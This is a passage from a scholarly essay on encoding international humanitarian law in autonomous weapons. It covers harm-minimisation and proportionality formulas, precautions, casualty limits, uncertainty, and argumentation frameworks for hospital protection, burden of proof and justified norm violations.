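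An attack that is too weak has the same effect. If a small drone could scratch the bridge for an advantage of 2 and a harm of 0.5, its ratio of 0.25 would rule out X and Y, and the goals test would then remove the drone, leaving no attack. Holding fire by mistake matters because a commander who learns that the system overlooks lawful attacks has a reason to stop relying on it.

Running the treaties test first would exclude V but not the drone, so the system should apply all the other tests before it minimises harm among the attacks that pass. The ICRC lists the requirements in roughly this order, putting lawful weapons, lawful targets and harm that is not excessive before feasible precautions. But *Proportionality in Context* (Drew, 2024), by a former legal officer in the Canadian forces, puts precautions before the proportionality test, so that the attacker asks whether the harm that remains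 after precautions is excessive.

The order of the two tests can change the result. Suppose that harm is excessive when it is more than 0.45 of the advantage, so that X is proportionate and Y is not. A system that first picks the less harmful attack picks Y, finds it disproportionate and holds fire. A system that tests proportionality first removes Y and allows X. The second result seems right, because the law can hardly require a commander to prefer an unlawful attack. Drew's order still makes sense for a single plan, where the staff change the timing or the weapon and then assess the remaining harm. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* argues that attackers must exhaust precautions both before and during the proportionality assessment. In a program, this would mean a loop in which, if every attack fails, the system looks for new ways to reduce the harm and tests again before it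 holds fire.

The merit of the 2022 ratio here is that its proportionality test sets a maximum for the same ratio, so if any attack is below the maximum, the attack with the lowest ratio is too. The 2023 product lacks this property, so a disproportionate attack could rule out a less harmful one in district B of the drone experiment.

The minimisation formulas also compare different targets, as well as different ways of attacking the same target. The treaty's duty to minimise harm concerns weapons and methods, and Article 57(3) covers the choice of target only when the advantages are similar. If X and Y were strikes on two different bridges, with advantages of 10 and 6, the case for requiring Y would be weaker. Some states may not be bound by any legal rule on choosing among targets. The United States has not joined the Protocol, and Just Security reports that the US Department of Defense's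 manual denies that the rule on choosing among targets is customary law. A system built for American forces would therefore need to compare weapons separately for each target, or the minimisation formula would impose a rule that the department rejects.

### Verifying, warning and cancelling

The other duties in Article 57 require an attacker to do something. *Principle of precautions*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), calls the whole group "active precautions" and describes them as additional obligations on those who plan, decide on or carry out attacks. Kwik and colleagues discuss verification, warning and cancellation but write no formula for them. One of the 2023 system's thirteen modules removes unlawful targets based on the information available, but none gathers more information or issues a warning.

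Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, even when they are already sure enough to fire. Suppose a drone estimates a 96% probability that a man is a combatant, its threshold for firing is 95%, and it could take a minute to circle again at no risk. The threshold allows it to fire, but the duty to verify requires another look. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the general idea that an attacker only has to reach a fixed level of certainty, partly because armed forces do not choose targets that way.

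A designer could make "look again" one of the system's options and calculate the value of the extra information. If the chance of a mistake is 4% and another look would catch three out of four mistakes, looking again would prevent a wrongful attack 3% of the time (0.04 × 0.75). If the system counts a wrongful attack as a loss of 10, the look is worth 0.3, and the drone should circle whenever the expected loss from delay is smaller than that. But this calculation treats attacking a civilian as a finite loss, which the distinction filter was meant to prevent. It is safer to use a checklist and forbid the system to fire until it has completed every check that is feasible in the time available.

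No comparison formula can make up for poor verification, because it would be comparing the wrong facts. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* points out that civilians die because attackers misidentify targets, as well as in attacks whose harm was carefully weighed. A contribution published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) places the duty to take a precaution on anyone with the authority and practical capability to take it, which can include soldiers carrying out the attack. It rejects the position of some states that certain precautions concern only commanders above a particular level. The people who send an autonomous weapon out of contact would therefore have to make sure in advance that it can perform the checks a soldier on the spot would have made.

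Warnings fit the value model better, because "warn, wait an hour, then strike" can be an option with its own scores. If a warning would empty the market next to a depot, the civilian score rises and the minimisation test will usually favour it. But the duty to warn is broader than this test. Suppose striking at once has an advantage of 0.8 and would kill ten people, while striking after a warning has an advantage of 0.7, because the enemy may move some of the shells, and would kill nine. The ratios are 12.5 and 12.9 deaths per unit of advantage, so the 2022 formula selects the immediate strike. Article 57 requires a warning unless circumstances do not permit it, and Kwik and colleagues take this exception to cover warnings that would compromise the success of the attack. If an advantage of 0.5 is enough for success, this warning would not compromise it, so the exception would not apply.

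The model can still help express the exception. A rule could exclude any strike made without a warning if the same strike would achieve the commander's goals after a warning. The thresholds would then determine whether the exception applies, but the duty to warn would come from the rule rather than the scores.

Of these duties, the model handles cancellation best, because the system keeps repeating its tests as new information arrives. But repeating all of them is excessive. If a new estimate gives another attack a ratio of 0.39 against the current attack's 0.40, the current attack fails the minimisation test, and a slightly different estimate a second later could reverse the result. A designer could let the system stop an attack immediately if the target is unlawful or the harm would be excessive, which are the grounds in Article 57, and change plans for other reasons only when the improvement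 is clear.

Repeating the tests also helps only if there is new data and a way to act on the result. McFarland (2022), in *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks*, argues that the people responsible for an autonomous weapon need enough information about the attack and enough ability to affect the weapon's behaviour as circumstances change. A missile that cannot report what it detects or break off its dive gives them neither the information nor the control, even if its scores were good at launch.

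## Proportionality: whether harm and advantage can be put on one scale

The least harmful attack available may still be disproportionate. Choosing between two bombs for one target only requires ranking the harm each would cause, but applying the proportionality rule requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage. These are different kinds of things, and many lawyers doubt that a program can weigh one against the other.

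### The two formulas

In 2022, Kwik and colleagues wrote the rule as a limit on a ratio. With IH for incidental harm and MA for military advantage, an attack is lawful if

> IH / MA ≤ *p*

The number *p* is the most harm that one unit of advantage can justify. If *p* is 2 and the system measures harm in deaths, an advantage of 5 can justify an attack that kills up to 10 civilians.

In 2023, Zurek and colleagues replaced harm with the civilian score, written Civ here, which rises as harm falls. In their version an attack passes if

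> MA ≤ *p* × Civ

The inequality in the published article can reject a valuable attack and allow a trivial one that does the same harm, although the valuable attack should be easier to justify. If *p* is 1 and both attacks have a civilian score of 2, an attack with an advantage of 8 fails because 8 is more than 2, and one with an advantage of 1 passes because 1 is less than 2. A typesetting error cannot fully explain the direction of the inequality, because the software for the drone experiment makes the same comparison.

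Turning the sign round would not repair the formula. An attack with an advantage of 1 would then pass with a civilian score of 0.5 and fail with a score of 2, so it would fail for doing less harm. Advantage and civilian protection both count in an attack's favour, which means they belong on the same side of the inequality. If Civ is simply 1/IH, the 2022 formula becomes

> MA × Civ ≥ 1/*p*

The two attacks now have products of 16 and 2. With *p* at 0.1, the product must reach 10, so the valuable attack passes and the trivial one fails. With *p* at 1, both pass, since a civilian score of 2 means a harm of only 0.5. The repair also stops the minimisation test from favouring a disproportionate attack over a proportionate one.

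A simpler fix is to store harm directly and require IH ≤ *p* × MA. This still works when the harm or the advantage is zero, whereas the other versions would have to divide by zero.

Even with a correct formula, the verdict depends heavily on *p*. In the drone experiment, the strike on Beta's president scored 0.95 for military advantage and 0.01 for civilians. If harm is 1 minus the civilian score, the ratio of harm to advantage is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. The strike is therefore narrowly excessive if *p* is 1 and lawful if *p* is 1.05.

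The answer also depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose *p* is 1, a strike on a headquarters has an advantage of 10 and a harm of 2, and a strike on a checkpoint has an advantage of 1 and a harm of 5. The checkpoint strike is excessive if judged alone, but the two strikes judged as one operation have a ratio of 7/11, or 0.64, and pass. Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, cites the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol for the view that an attack carried out in concert at several places has to be judged as a whole. A program therefore needs a rule for when strikes count as one attack, or a planner could make an unlawful strike pass by grouping it with a valuable one.

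### The argument that no program could apply the rule

The case against encoding proportionality has three premises:

1. The rule compares civilian harm with military advantage.
2. Civilian harm and military advantage share no unit.
3. A computer can compare two things only on a common scale.

If all three are true, no computer can apply the rule. Part of this argument dates back to the conference that drafted the Protocol between 1974 and 1977. Schmitt and Schauss report that some delegates objected to comparing things with no common measure, fearing that an attacker could always claim enough advantage to override the protection of civilians. Sari adds in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* that some states opposed any such rule because it would in effect permit attacks that kill civilians. States agreed to the rule after making it subject to the duties of precaution.

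The final wording weakens the first premise. The ICRC's draft referred to losses "disproportionate" to the advantage, while the final text uses "excessive". Zając takes this as a sign that the drafters knew nobody could weigh harm against advantage exactly. Schmitt and Schauss likewise deny that the rule is a strict balancing test, in which even slightly more harm than advantage bars an attack. They agree with the *Harvard Manual*, an expert restatement of the law on air and missile warfare, that harm is excessive when there is a "significant imbalance".

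The word "excessive" also does not imply a fixed proportion. Both formulas use a single *p*, which in the 2022 version means that ten times the advantage always justifies ten times the harm. A lawyer could reasonably argue instead that the acceptable harm rises more slowly as the advantage grows. A designer can allow for this by replacing *p* × MA with any function that rises with advantage, such as a curve that flattens out.

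However, the attacker still has to consider harm "in relation to" advantage. One passage in the ICRC's commentary treats excessive damage as if it meant *extensive* damage, but Zając rejects this reading and the treaty's wording is against it. If the reading were right, a program could apply a cap on civilian harm without knowing anything about the target, and the first premise would be false.

Another proposal would replace the comparison with a count. Luigi Daniele argues that civilian harm is "incidental" only if it is the lesser effect of an attack. On his view, if an attack is likely to affect at least as many civilians and civilian objects as military objectives, the proportionality rule does not apply and the attack is indiscriminate. A program could check that easily, and it would forbid the strike on the depot because ten shoppers outnumber one depot. Sari replies that harm is incidental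 when it is a fortuitous and undesired consequence of an attack on a military objective, and that the word implies no relationship of proportion. He thinks Daniele's reading contradicts state practice and would not work in military operations. If Sari is right, a headcount cannot replace the proportionality test.

The second premise is mostly true. Zając asks whether an attacker may kill three enemy soldiers if two civilians will also die, with nothing else at stake. He finds that even when every fact is given, the answer depends on the setting, so the trade might be acceptable in fierce urban fighting but not elsewhere. Different kinds of civilian harm also lack a common unit. Zając thinks anyone who claimed that saving a life justifies making seven families homeless, but not eight, would seem insane.

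Harm and advantage can sometimes both be counted in lives, because an attack may save lives as well as take them. Zając discusses an American captain under fire, with two wounded men to evacuate, who fired missiles at a building he knew contained a mother and child. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that a nation must trade its soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives at roughly one to one. On that view, if the two men would otherwise have died, the captain's decision was just about acceptable, but it would have been wrong if two mothers and four children had been inside. Commanders can rarely predict how many lives an attack will save, though, and destroying a tank or taking a hill usually helps in ways nobody can convert into a number of lives saved.

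### Comparing without a common scale

The third premise is the weakest, because people often compare things that have no common unit. Without needing a unit of misfortune, anyone can tell that losing a house is worse than losing an umbrella. Zając makes the same point about war. He expects reasonable people to agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank is almost always excessive, and that killing one usually is not.

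A program can use clear cases of this kind as precedents. It needs to rank targets by military advantage and outcomes by civilian harm, but it doesn't need to convert one into the other. An attack is lawful if it brings at least as much advantage as one that lawyers have accepted and does no more harm. It is excessive if it brings no more advantage than one they have rejected and does at least as much harm. The resulting ranking of cases is a *partial order*, which means that some pairs of cases are left unranked.

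Suppose the staff rank five targets by advantage, from highest to lowest: command post, depot, bridge, truck, motorcycle. Suppose also that lawyers have accepted ten civilian deaths for the depot, but rejected ten for the truck and a thousand for the depot.

| New attack | Expected deaths | Nearest precedent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command post | 8 | More advantage and less harm than the depot with ten deaths | Lawful |
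| Motorcycle | 12 | Less advantage and more harm than the truck with ten deaths | Excessive |
| Bridge | 2,000 | Less advantage and more harm than the depot with a thousand deaths | Excessive |
| Bridge | 6 | None that settles it | Undecided |
| Depot | 300 | None that settles it | Undecided |

The program never converts deaths into advantage, which shows that a computer does not need a common scale. However, it cannot decide the attacks in the last two rows. Verheij's result about replacing an ordering with numbers does not help with them, because it applies only to orderings in which any two cases can be compared. A weapon in contact with its commander could refer these attacks to a person, but one out of contact would have to hold fire.

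Lawyers can shrink the undecided area by settling more cases. Enough precedents would fix the greatest acceptable harm for every level of advantage. That would amount to an exchange rate between harm and advantage, though people would have reached it by judging individual cases rather than by choosing a value for *p*.

A coarser method, which Zając describes and credits to J. D. Wright, grades both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, giving nine combinations. Substantial advantage with marginal harm is clearly proportionate, and the reverse is clearly excessive. Where the grades match, Wright counts the attack as proportionate but advises against it in counter-insurgency. Zając objects that officers who used to argue about what counts as "excessive" will now argue about what counts as "moderate". That is true, but the method at least shows a designer which combinations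 need an answer.

Defenders of encoding can also point out that human commanders weigh harm against advantage without a common unit. If the missing unit made the comparison impossible, soldiers could not follow the rule and judges could not enforce it. This shows that the comparison is possible, but not that a program can make it. Zając himself thinks that no software short of human-level intelligence could judge excessiveness, because the judgement requires a detailed understanding of the social and ethical setting. He based this 2023 claim on what the judgement involves, not on tests of any system. He also notes that commanders tend to overestimate the advantage of moves they favour and to value their own troops above enemy civilians.

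Critics of AI decision-support software object to quantification even when a person makes the final decision. They trace the habit of quantifying to the Vietnam War and expect software to strengthen it. An officer who sees a number for harm and a number for advantage may start to treat proportionality as arithmetic, especially under time pressure. Displacement, psychological injury and lost livelihoods may be left out of the assessment because they are hard to count. The critics would rather train officers to compare a proposed attack with past ones and to check earlier forecasts against the harm that followed.

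Their remedy is close to the method of precedents, so it does not rule out every kind of encoding. Their point about omitted harm is harder to answer. If a system counts only deaths, its results can be too permissive even if its formula is correct, whatever the value of *p*.

### Price tags and casualty thresholds

Zając's own solution is to leave the judgement of excessiveness to people. He is writing about the ethics of war, but he starts from the legal wording. He separates three tasks: estimating civilian harm, assessing military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. He argues that software can do the first because predicting what an explosion will do to a building is physics, and armed forces already use programs for it. People would do the other two before the attack, in one of three ways.

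The most cautious option is to use autonomous weapons only where they will do no appreciable civilian harm, so that no proportionality judgement is needed. Zając thinks this would still allow most naval combat, almost all air-to-air combat, and fighting in places such as deserts and fortified zones. Commanders could also define areas and time periods that they expect to be free of civilians.

For a strike on a specific target, a commander can set the greatest acceptable harm in advance. The weapon estimates the harm and attacks only if the estimate is within that limit. Zając stresses that such a limit expires, because a target's military value can change. A rail link that matters to enemy supplies will probably matter as much tomorrow, but a house at the centre of the enemy's defences may be worthless to both sides within an hour.

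The most controversial option extends this to whole classes of target, such as tanks or artillery pieces, with limits that Zając calls "price tags". Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths they would accept to destroy a generic tank in a particular sector. The limit would reflect only the advantage of wearing down the enemy's forces, which is present in almost every case. If a particular tank is also blocking a vital road, the limit leaves out that extra advantage, so the weapon attacks less readily than a well-informed commander would.

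With either kind of limit, the weapon checks only

> IH ≤ *c*

where *c* is the number that a person has supplied. It takes the place of *p* × MA, so nobody has to give the advantage a score or choose a general exchange rate. This is a real simplification. The cost is that an investigator who finds a limit of three in the weapon's records cannot tell from the number whether the commander thought tanks very valuable or civilian deaths not very serious. The force would have to record its reasons separately.

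Several lawyers reject assigning military targets a value in civilian lives. Marcus Wagner has written that nobody can determine the value of destroying a radar installation *a priori*, and Louise Doswald-Beck has written that nobody can say a factory is worth a given number of civilians. Zając agrees that a value fixed outside any particular war would be meaningless, and that a limit of exactly 241 deaths would be absurd. But he argues that a commander can set a value a few hours ahead, since artillery shells and torpedoes also take time to arrive. He adds that the proportionality rule would be unworkable if nobody could name, for a given target, one number of deaths that is clearly excessive and a lower number that clearly is not.

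Daniele Amoroso objects that price tags trivialise the proportionality judgement and ignore differences between victims. He gives more weight to children, for example. Zając refuses to rank civilian lives. He also compares price tags to the formulas used to allocate scarce COVID vaccines, a decision few people would have wanted to leave to a local doctor's intuition.

These replies work better for some targets than for others. The generic value of a tank is not always a safe minimum. Zając admits that a weapon may fail to detect that a tank is broken down or abandoned, so attacking it gains little, and that destroying hardware may gain nothing when the enemy is about to surrender. The fortieth tank of a beaten unit may also be worth less than the first, though a programmer could lower the limit on acceptable harm as the weapons destroy more targets. The duty to minimise harm still applies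 below that limit.

The casualty thresholds that armed forces already use differ from numerical values assigned to harm and advantage, though the two are easily confused. Schmitt and Schauss describe the American method of *collateral damage estimation*, which takes account of the weapon, the distance from the blast, the density of the population and the strength of nearby buildings. The result determines how senior the officer approving the attack must be. They note that the method is not strictly a tool for assessing proportionality.

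Suppose an attack expected to kill more than five civilians needs a general's approval. A strike on a truck that would kill four does not need that approval, but it may well be excessive. A strike on a depot that would kill ten does need it, and the general may lawfully give it. The threshold does not depend on the target's value, so it cannot show whether the harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. A system that used it as the legal limit would permit some unlawful attacks and refuse some lawful ones.

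### What experts agree on

Choosing *p*, or a list of assigned values, would be easier if experts gave similar answers. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that tested whether they do. The participants were legal and moral experts in eleven countries, military officers in two, and laypeople. The experiment also tested whether judgements responded to the factors that ought to matter and how well they resisted bias.

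Unlike the laypeople, the experts and officers in *Unreliable Protection* responded well to the relevant factors, but the experts did not converge in their judgements. *In Bello Proportionality* (de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022), a philosophical sequel, describes this as a failure to reach reasonable convergence on how many civilians an attacker may kill as a side effect of hitting a legitimate military target. In a separate experiment, reported in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024), 331 lawyers and legal academics judged targeted killings of suspected terrorists, and their judgements also responded to the relevant facts.

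Experts can respond to the same factors and still disagree about the answer. In this invented example, three experts say how many deaths they would accept for each of two targets.

| Expert | Depot | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 1 |
| C | 80 | 4 |

All three accept more deaths for the depot than for the truck, so they agree that a greater advantage should raise the limit. But the highest of their limits for the depot is sixteen times the lowest. If the depot's advantage is 10, their answers imply values of 0.5, 2 and 8 for *p*.

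Even that calculation assumes that the experts agree about the depot's advantage. Expert C may be more tolerant of civilian deaths, or may think the depot more important. The answers fit both explanations, because the formula uses only the product *p* × MA. If a designer multiplies every advantage score by ten and divides *p* by ten, the same attacks still count as excessive. A treaty or military manual therefore could not settle the matter by specifying a value for *p* unless it also specified how to score advantage.

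Taking the middle answer, 20, would give the system a precise limit that two of the three experts reject. Zając sees consistency as an advantage, and it is one when the limit is defensible. If the limit isn't defensible, every weapon that uses it will make the same mistake in every attack the limit affects, whereas commanders who disagree make different mistakes.

A designer can instead use the disagreement. For the depot, all three experts accept five deaths and all three reject more than 80. The system could treat attacks in those ranges as settled and those in between as doubtful. It then needs a rule for the doubtful attacks, on which authorities also differ. Zając says the law as it stands lets an attack go ahead when its proportionality is in doubt, although the ICRC's commentary says the interests of civilians should prevail where there is reason for hesitation. Adil Haque argues that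 soldiers are ethically required to refrain unless an attack is clearly proportionate. For a weapon that cannot judge proportionality itself, Haque's policy is the better default. It would often stop the weapon from attacking, and more often the more the experts disagree.

### Two certain deaths or a small chance of a hundred

So far each attack has had a known number of deaths. Now suppose one attack is certain to kill two civilians, and another has a 2% chance of starting a fire that kills a hundred and otherwise harms nobody. The expected number of deaths is two in both cases, since 0.02 × 100 = 2. A commander might still see a large difference between them, because the second attack will probably kill nobody but could kill a hundred.

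Legal authorities disagree on how to count uncertain harm. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the *Tallinn Manual* experts all excluded harm that is merely possible but split over the rest. The majority held that any harm an attacker expects counts in full, however uncertain it is. A minority held that less likely harm needs less advantage to justify it. The *Harvard Manual* counts harm only if it is more likely than not.

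| Approach | Two certain deaths count as | A 2% chance of a hundred deaths counts as |
|---|---|---|
| *Tallinn Manual* minority | 2 | 2 |
| *Tallinn Manual* majority, if the fire is expected | 2 | 100 |
| *Tallinn Manual* majority, if the fire is speculative | 2 | 0 |
| *Harvard Manual* | 2 | 0 |

Schmitt and Schauss side with the minority. Counting unlikely harm in full would restrict attacks too much, they argue, while ignoring it would disregard a real risk to civilians. They express the rule as a comparison:

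> Σ [V(civilian) × P(harm)] excessive relative to V(effect) × P(effect)

The left side multiplies the value of each civilian or civilian object at risk by the probability of harming it, then adds up the results. The right side multiplies the value of the military effect by the probability of achieving it. They offer the formula as a way of thinking and warn that using it for mechanical calculation would badly distort their intent. The formula also has no *p*, because they leave the meaning of "excessive" to the reasonable attacker.

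The right-hand side weights the value of success by its probability, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an attack is certain to do a harm of 2, success would be worth 10, and the threshold *p* is 0.5. If success is certain, the ratio is 0.2 and the attack is lawful. If the chance of success is 30%, the anticipated advantage is only 3, the ratio is 0.67, and the attack is excessive. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal used the same reasoning against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, arguing that a target's value must be considered relative to the likelihood of actually hitting it.

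The left-hand side of the formula treats attacks with different risks as equally harmful. If a hundred people each run a separate 2% risk, the sum is again 2, but the chance that nobody dies is only about 13%, and a hundred deaths are practically impossible. With the fire, the chance that nobody dies is 98%. The attack with two certain deaths also has a sum of 2.

The 2023 model has the same flaw, and a cut-off *t* of 5% would remove the fire from the sum. If the civilian score really is inversely proportional to harm, it causes a further problem, because the system averages scores rather than deaths. Suppose the score is 1/(1 + deaths), where adding 1 avoids division by zero. Two certain deaths then score 0.33, while the attack with the fire scores 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1/101, or about 0.98 out of 1. The two attacks have the same expected number of deaths, but the system would strongly favour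 the one that might kill a hundred people. Averaging the deaths before converting them into a score would prevent this.

A penalty that grows faster than the number of deaths has its own drawback. Squaring the deaths before averaging gives 4 for the two certain deaths and 200 for the fire, but it also makes ten certain deaths a hundred times as bad as one, and nothing in the treaty supports that. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (Zurek et al., 2024) is a position paper that raises this problem for discussion.

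Lawyers also disagree about how far into the future the estimate should reach. Suppose an attack on a bridge will also cut a city's electricity for several days. Zając points out that some people will then die of treatable conditions because their phones are dead and they can't call an ambulance, and he thinks it would be callous to leave these deaths out. Schmitt and Schauss also count foreseeable indirect harm. The US Department of Defense's manual excludes remote harm as too difficult to predict. Two systems with the same *p* could therefore produce different verdicts on the bridge if one counts these deaths and the other doesn't.

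All of these calculations depend on a probability that may be wrong. If the chance of the fire is really 5%, the expected number of deaths is five, and an attack that seemed to be within a limit of three exceeds it. Forces also have the least data on rare disasters. *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* (Chapa, 2024) argues that military institutions have a moral obligation to improve commanders' predictions of an attack's good and harmful effects whenever they can. Where predictions remain poor, a system could use the high end of the plausible range for harm and the low end for advantage. It would then refuse the attack if 5% were a plausible estimate of the chance of fire, even if 2% were the most likely one.

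## Exceptions, presumptions and justified violations: norms as arguments

The proportionality test depends on amounts of harm and advantage, but many other rules on attack do not. They consist of a ban, an exception to it and often a condition on the exception. A system has to work out which of these prevails on the facts, and one way to do this is to treat each norm as an argument that other arguments can defeat.

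The rule protecting hospitals has an exception, which is itself limited. Under Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention (1949), a civilian hospital keeps its protection unless someone uses it, outside its humanitarian duties, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, protection ends only after a warning has gone unheeded, and the warning must set a reasonable time limit in all appropriate cases. Harmful acts do not include nursing wounded soldiers or keeping small arms that staff have taken from them and not yet handed in.

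### A mortar in the courtyard

Suppose soldiers are firing a mortar from a hospital courtyard, and the force under fire wants to hit back. Five arguments cover the rule:

- *Target*: "we may attack this hospital."
- *Hospital*: "nobody may attack a hospital."
- *Misuse*: "this hospital has lost its protection, because the enemy is firing from it."
- *Warning*: "protection ends only once a warning has gone unheeded, and none has."
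- *Ignored*: "we gave them six hours to stop, and they are still firing."

Each argument after the first attacks the one above it, so the arrows form a chain without loops, and there is only one preferred extension.

If the force has given no warning, *Ignored* is not available and nothing attacks *Warning*. The system accepts *Warning* and deletes *Misuse*. That leaves *Hospital* without an attacker, so the system accepts it and deletes *Target*. If the force has given a warning and the six hours have passed, the system accepts *Ignored* and deletes *Warning*. It then accepts *Misuse*, deletes *Hospital* and accepts *Target*.

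| Argument | No warning given | Warning ignored |
|---|---|---|
| *Ignored* | Not available | Accepted |
| *Warning* | Accepted | Rejected |
| *Misuse* | Rejected | Accepted |
| *Hospital* | Accepted | Rejected |
| *Target* | Rejected | Accepted |

This calculation uses no values. The answer is the same whether the mortar is a nuisance or is delaying an entire army, because a larger military gain adds no argument to the graph. If the soldiers obey the warning and leave, *Warning* stands again and the hospital is protected. *Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals* (Rao and Breitegger, 2025), written by legal advisers at the ICRC, also says that the law allows no military response against the hospital once the harmful acts stop.

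New objections are easy to add. For example, if the evidence of misuse were a few rifles in a storeroom, the hospital's staff could answer *Misuse* by showing that they had taken the rifles from patients.

### Losing one protection and keeping another

A hospital has special protection as a hospital and general protection as a civilian object. Jourdan (2026) argues in *When loss of protection does not permit attack* that an attacker must show that both have ended. The special protection ends when a harmful act is followed by an unheeded warning, but the general protection ends only if the hospital becomes a military objective.

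The graph therefore needs another branch. *Civilian* ("this building is not a military objective") attacks *Target* directly, and *Objective* ("its use contributes to military action, and attacking it would bring a definite advantage") attacks *Civilian*. *Target* now stands only if the system has rejected both *Hospital* and *Civilian*. *Objective* is easy to support when a mortar is still firing, but harder when the hospital's radio occasionally passes on a message for the army.

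| Special protection | General protection | Non-violent interference | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Lost | Kept | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Kept | Lost | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Lost | Lost | Allowed | Subject to the remaining rules |

In the second row, according to Jourdan, a force may search the building for weapons or disrupt the military messages if the measure is effective and proportionate to the harmful act. The force must still respect the patients and any staff who took no part in that act.

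Lawyers disagree about how often that row applies. Jourdan quotes an ICRC commentary that says it is "hard to conceive" of a harmful act that would not turn the hospital into a military objective, and reports that military manuals often fail to separate the two losses. An older commentary treats them as the same. Jourdan thinks some harmful acts contribute to military action too indirectly or speculatively to justify an attack. In the graph, the dispute is over whether an arrow should run from *Misuse* to *Civilian* as well as to *Hospital*. A programmer who followed the older commentary would add that arrow, and the system would then treat a hospital as a target after any harmful act and an unheeded warning. A lawyer reviewing the design could see the arrow and object to it.

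Accepting *Target* should not trigger a strike, because the attack must still satisfy the rules on proportionality and precautions. Rao and Breitegger add that the duty to collect and care for the wounded continues, and that this arguably shifts the balance further towards preserving medical care.

### Who loses when the evidence is unclear

A framework works with whatever arguments it receives, including false ones. Suppose an attacker wrongly believes that the enemy is using a hospital as an observation post and warns the staff to stop. The staff have nothing to stop, so nothing changes, and the attacker concludes that they ignored the warning. If nobody disputes the allegation, the system accepts *Misuse* and *Ignored* and concludes that the hospital has lost its special protection.

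Disputed allegations of this kind are common. Jourdan notes that Russia justified bombing a maternity hospital in Mariupol in 2022 by alleging that members of the Azov battalion were inside, and that Israel justified its 2023 operation in Al-Shifa hospital by alleging that Hamas was still using it. Rao and Breitegger observe that such claims are easy to make and hard to refute, partly because no treaty defines "acts harmful to the enemy". In the ICRC's *Attacks on the medical mission* (2026), medical practitioners call for good-faith interpretations of the conditions for losing protection. Software can apply those conditions consistently, but it still depends on people to supply its premises honestly.

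What a designer can settle is who loses when the evidence does not decide the matter. Lawyers call this the *burden of proof*. The presumption of civilian status in Article 50 places it on the attacker. Suppose a drone sees a man with a rifle on a hillside:

- *Shoot*: "we may attack this man."
- *Presumed*: "his status is in doubt, so he counts as a civilian." This attacks *Shoot*.
- *Fighter*: "he is a combatant, because he arrived with an armed patrol." This attacks *Presumed*.
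- *Farmer*: "he is guarding his goats, and the patrol only passed by." This attacks *Fighter*, and *Fighter* attacks it in return.

If the drone has no evidence about the man, neither *Fighter* nor *Farmer* is available. The system accepts *Presumed*, which needs no evidence, and rejects *Shoot*. If the drone has evidence for both, *Fighter* and *Farmer* form a loop, which gives two preferred extensions, one containing *Fighter* and *Shoot* and the other containing *Farmer* and *Presumed*.

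The burden of proof depends on how the system uses this result. If it may fire whenever *Shoot* appears in at least one extension, the man in effect has to prove that he is a civilian. If it may fire only when *Shoot* appears in every extension, the attacker has to prove that the man is not. Article 50 requires the second rule. In a criminal trial, the same deadlock may prevent a conviction, because the prosecution carries the burden of proof.

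A burden of proof is different from a *standard* of proof, which specifies how good the evidence must be. Somebody still has to set that standard for each argument. The framework guarantees only that if the evidence does not settle the question, it is resolved in the civilian's favour.

Rao and Breitegger describe a similar presumption of neutrality for hospitals. They also treat the warning as a way to test the evidence, because it allows time to verify the allegation and correct mistakes.

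### When an agent breaks a norm for the sake of its purpose

The exceptions so far were all written down in advance. Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that agents should be able to violate norms because drones and driverless cars will meet situations that nobody foresaw. One of their examples is a park with bollards that keep vehicles out. If a visitor has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance, so a measure meant to protect visitors may lead to one's death. A filter has the same weakness. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019) later objected, in *Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, that such designs reduce "should not" to "can not".

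On their account, people arrive at norms by reasoning about values. They illustrate this with the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer each insect can work, which protects life in winter, or play, which brings pleasure. A community that ranks life above pleasure adopts a norm that everyone must work in summer. The norm then replaces the arguments that led to it, and members follow it without repeating the reasoning.

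An *exception* stops the norm from applying. Bench-Capon and Modgil represent this with an extended argumentation framework, in which an argument can attack an arrow between two others. Here, the argument "this one cannot work" attacks the arrow from the norm to "play". The norm is undefeated and remains in force, but an insect that relies on the exception has not violated it.

The same device would work for the hospital. *Misuse* would attack the arrow from *Hospital* to *Target* without defeating *Hospital* itself. The verdict on *Target* would not change, but if the programmer had written a single norm protecting the hospital and its patients, the record would be more accurate, because the exception would block only one consequence of that norm. Its other consequences, such as the duty to care for the patients, would still apply.

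A *justified violation* goes further, because an argument defeats the norm itself: the agent breaks the norm for a reason that justifies or at least excuses doing so. Bench-Capon and Modgil's main example is the British rule that drivers keep to the left, which serves progress and safety. When a parked car blocks the lane, the driver can stop, cross to the right or mount the pavement. They compare the driver's possible moves with those of an oncoming driver. If a car is coming, crossing risks a head-on collision, and most people would obey the rule and wait. If the road is clear, crossing promotes progress without reducing safety. It is also better than mounting the pavement, where there might be a pedestrian. The driver can therefore use reasoning about values to decide both whether to break the rule and how. If the same situation keeps arising, lawmakers can turn the violation into an exception.

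Some later work uses the terms differently. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a learning agent and software "avatars" of the people concerned, which debate the agent's norms. In one example, a norm forbids stopping on the road, with an exception for taxis, which need to let customers in and out. An agent commits a violation only if it breaks a norm that no argument has defeated. Under Bench-Capon and Modgil's definition, an agent that defeats a norm and breaks it has still committed a violation, though an excused one. Their definition is much safer for a weapon, because investigators can search the records for every broken rule and decide for themselves whether the excuse was good enough.

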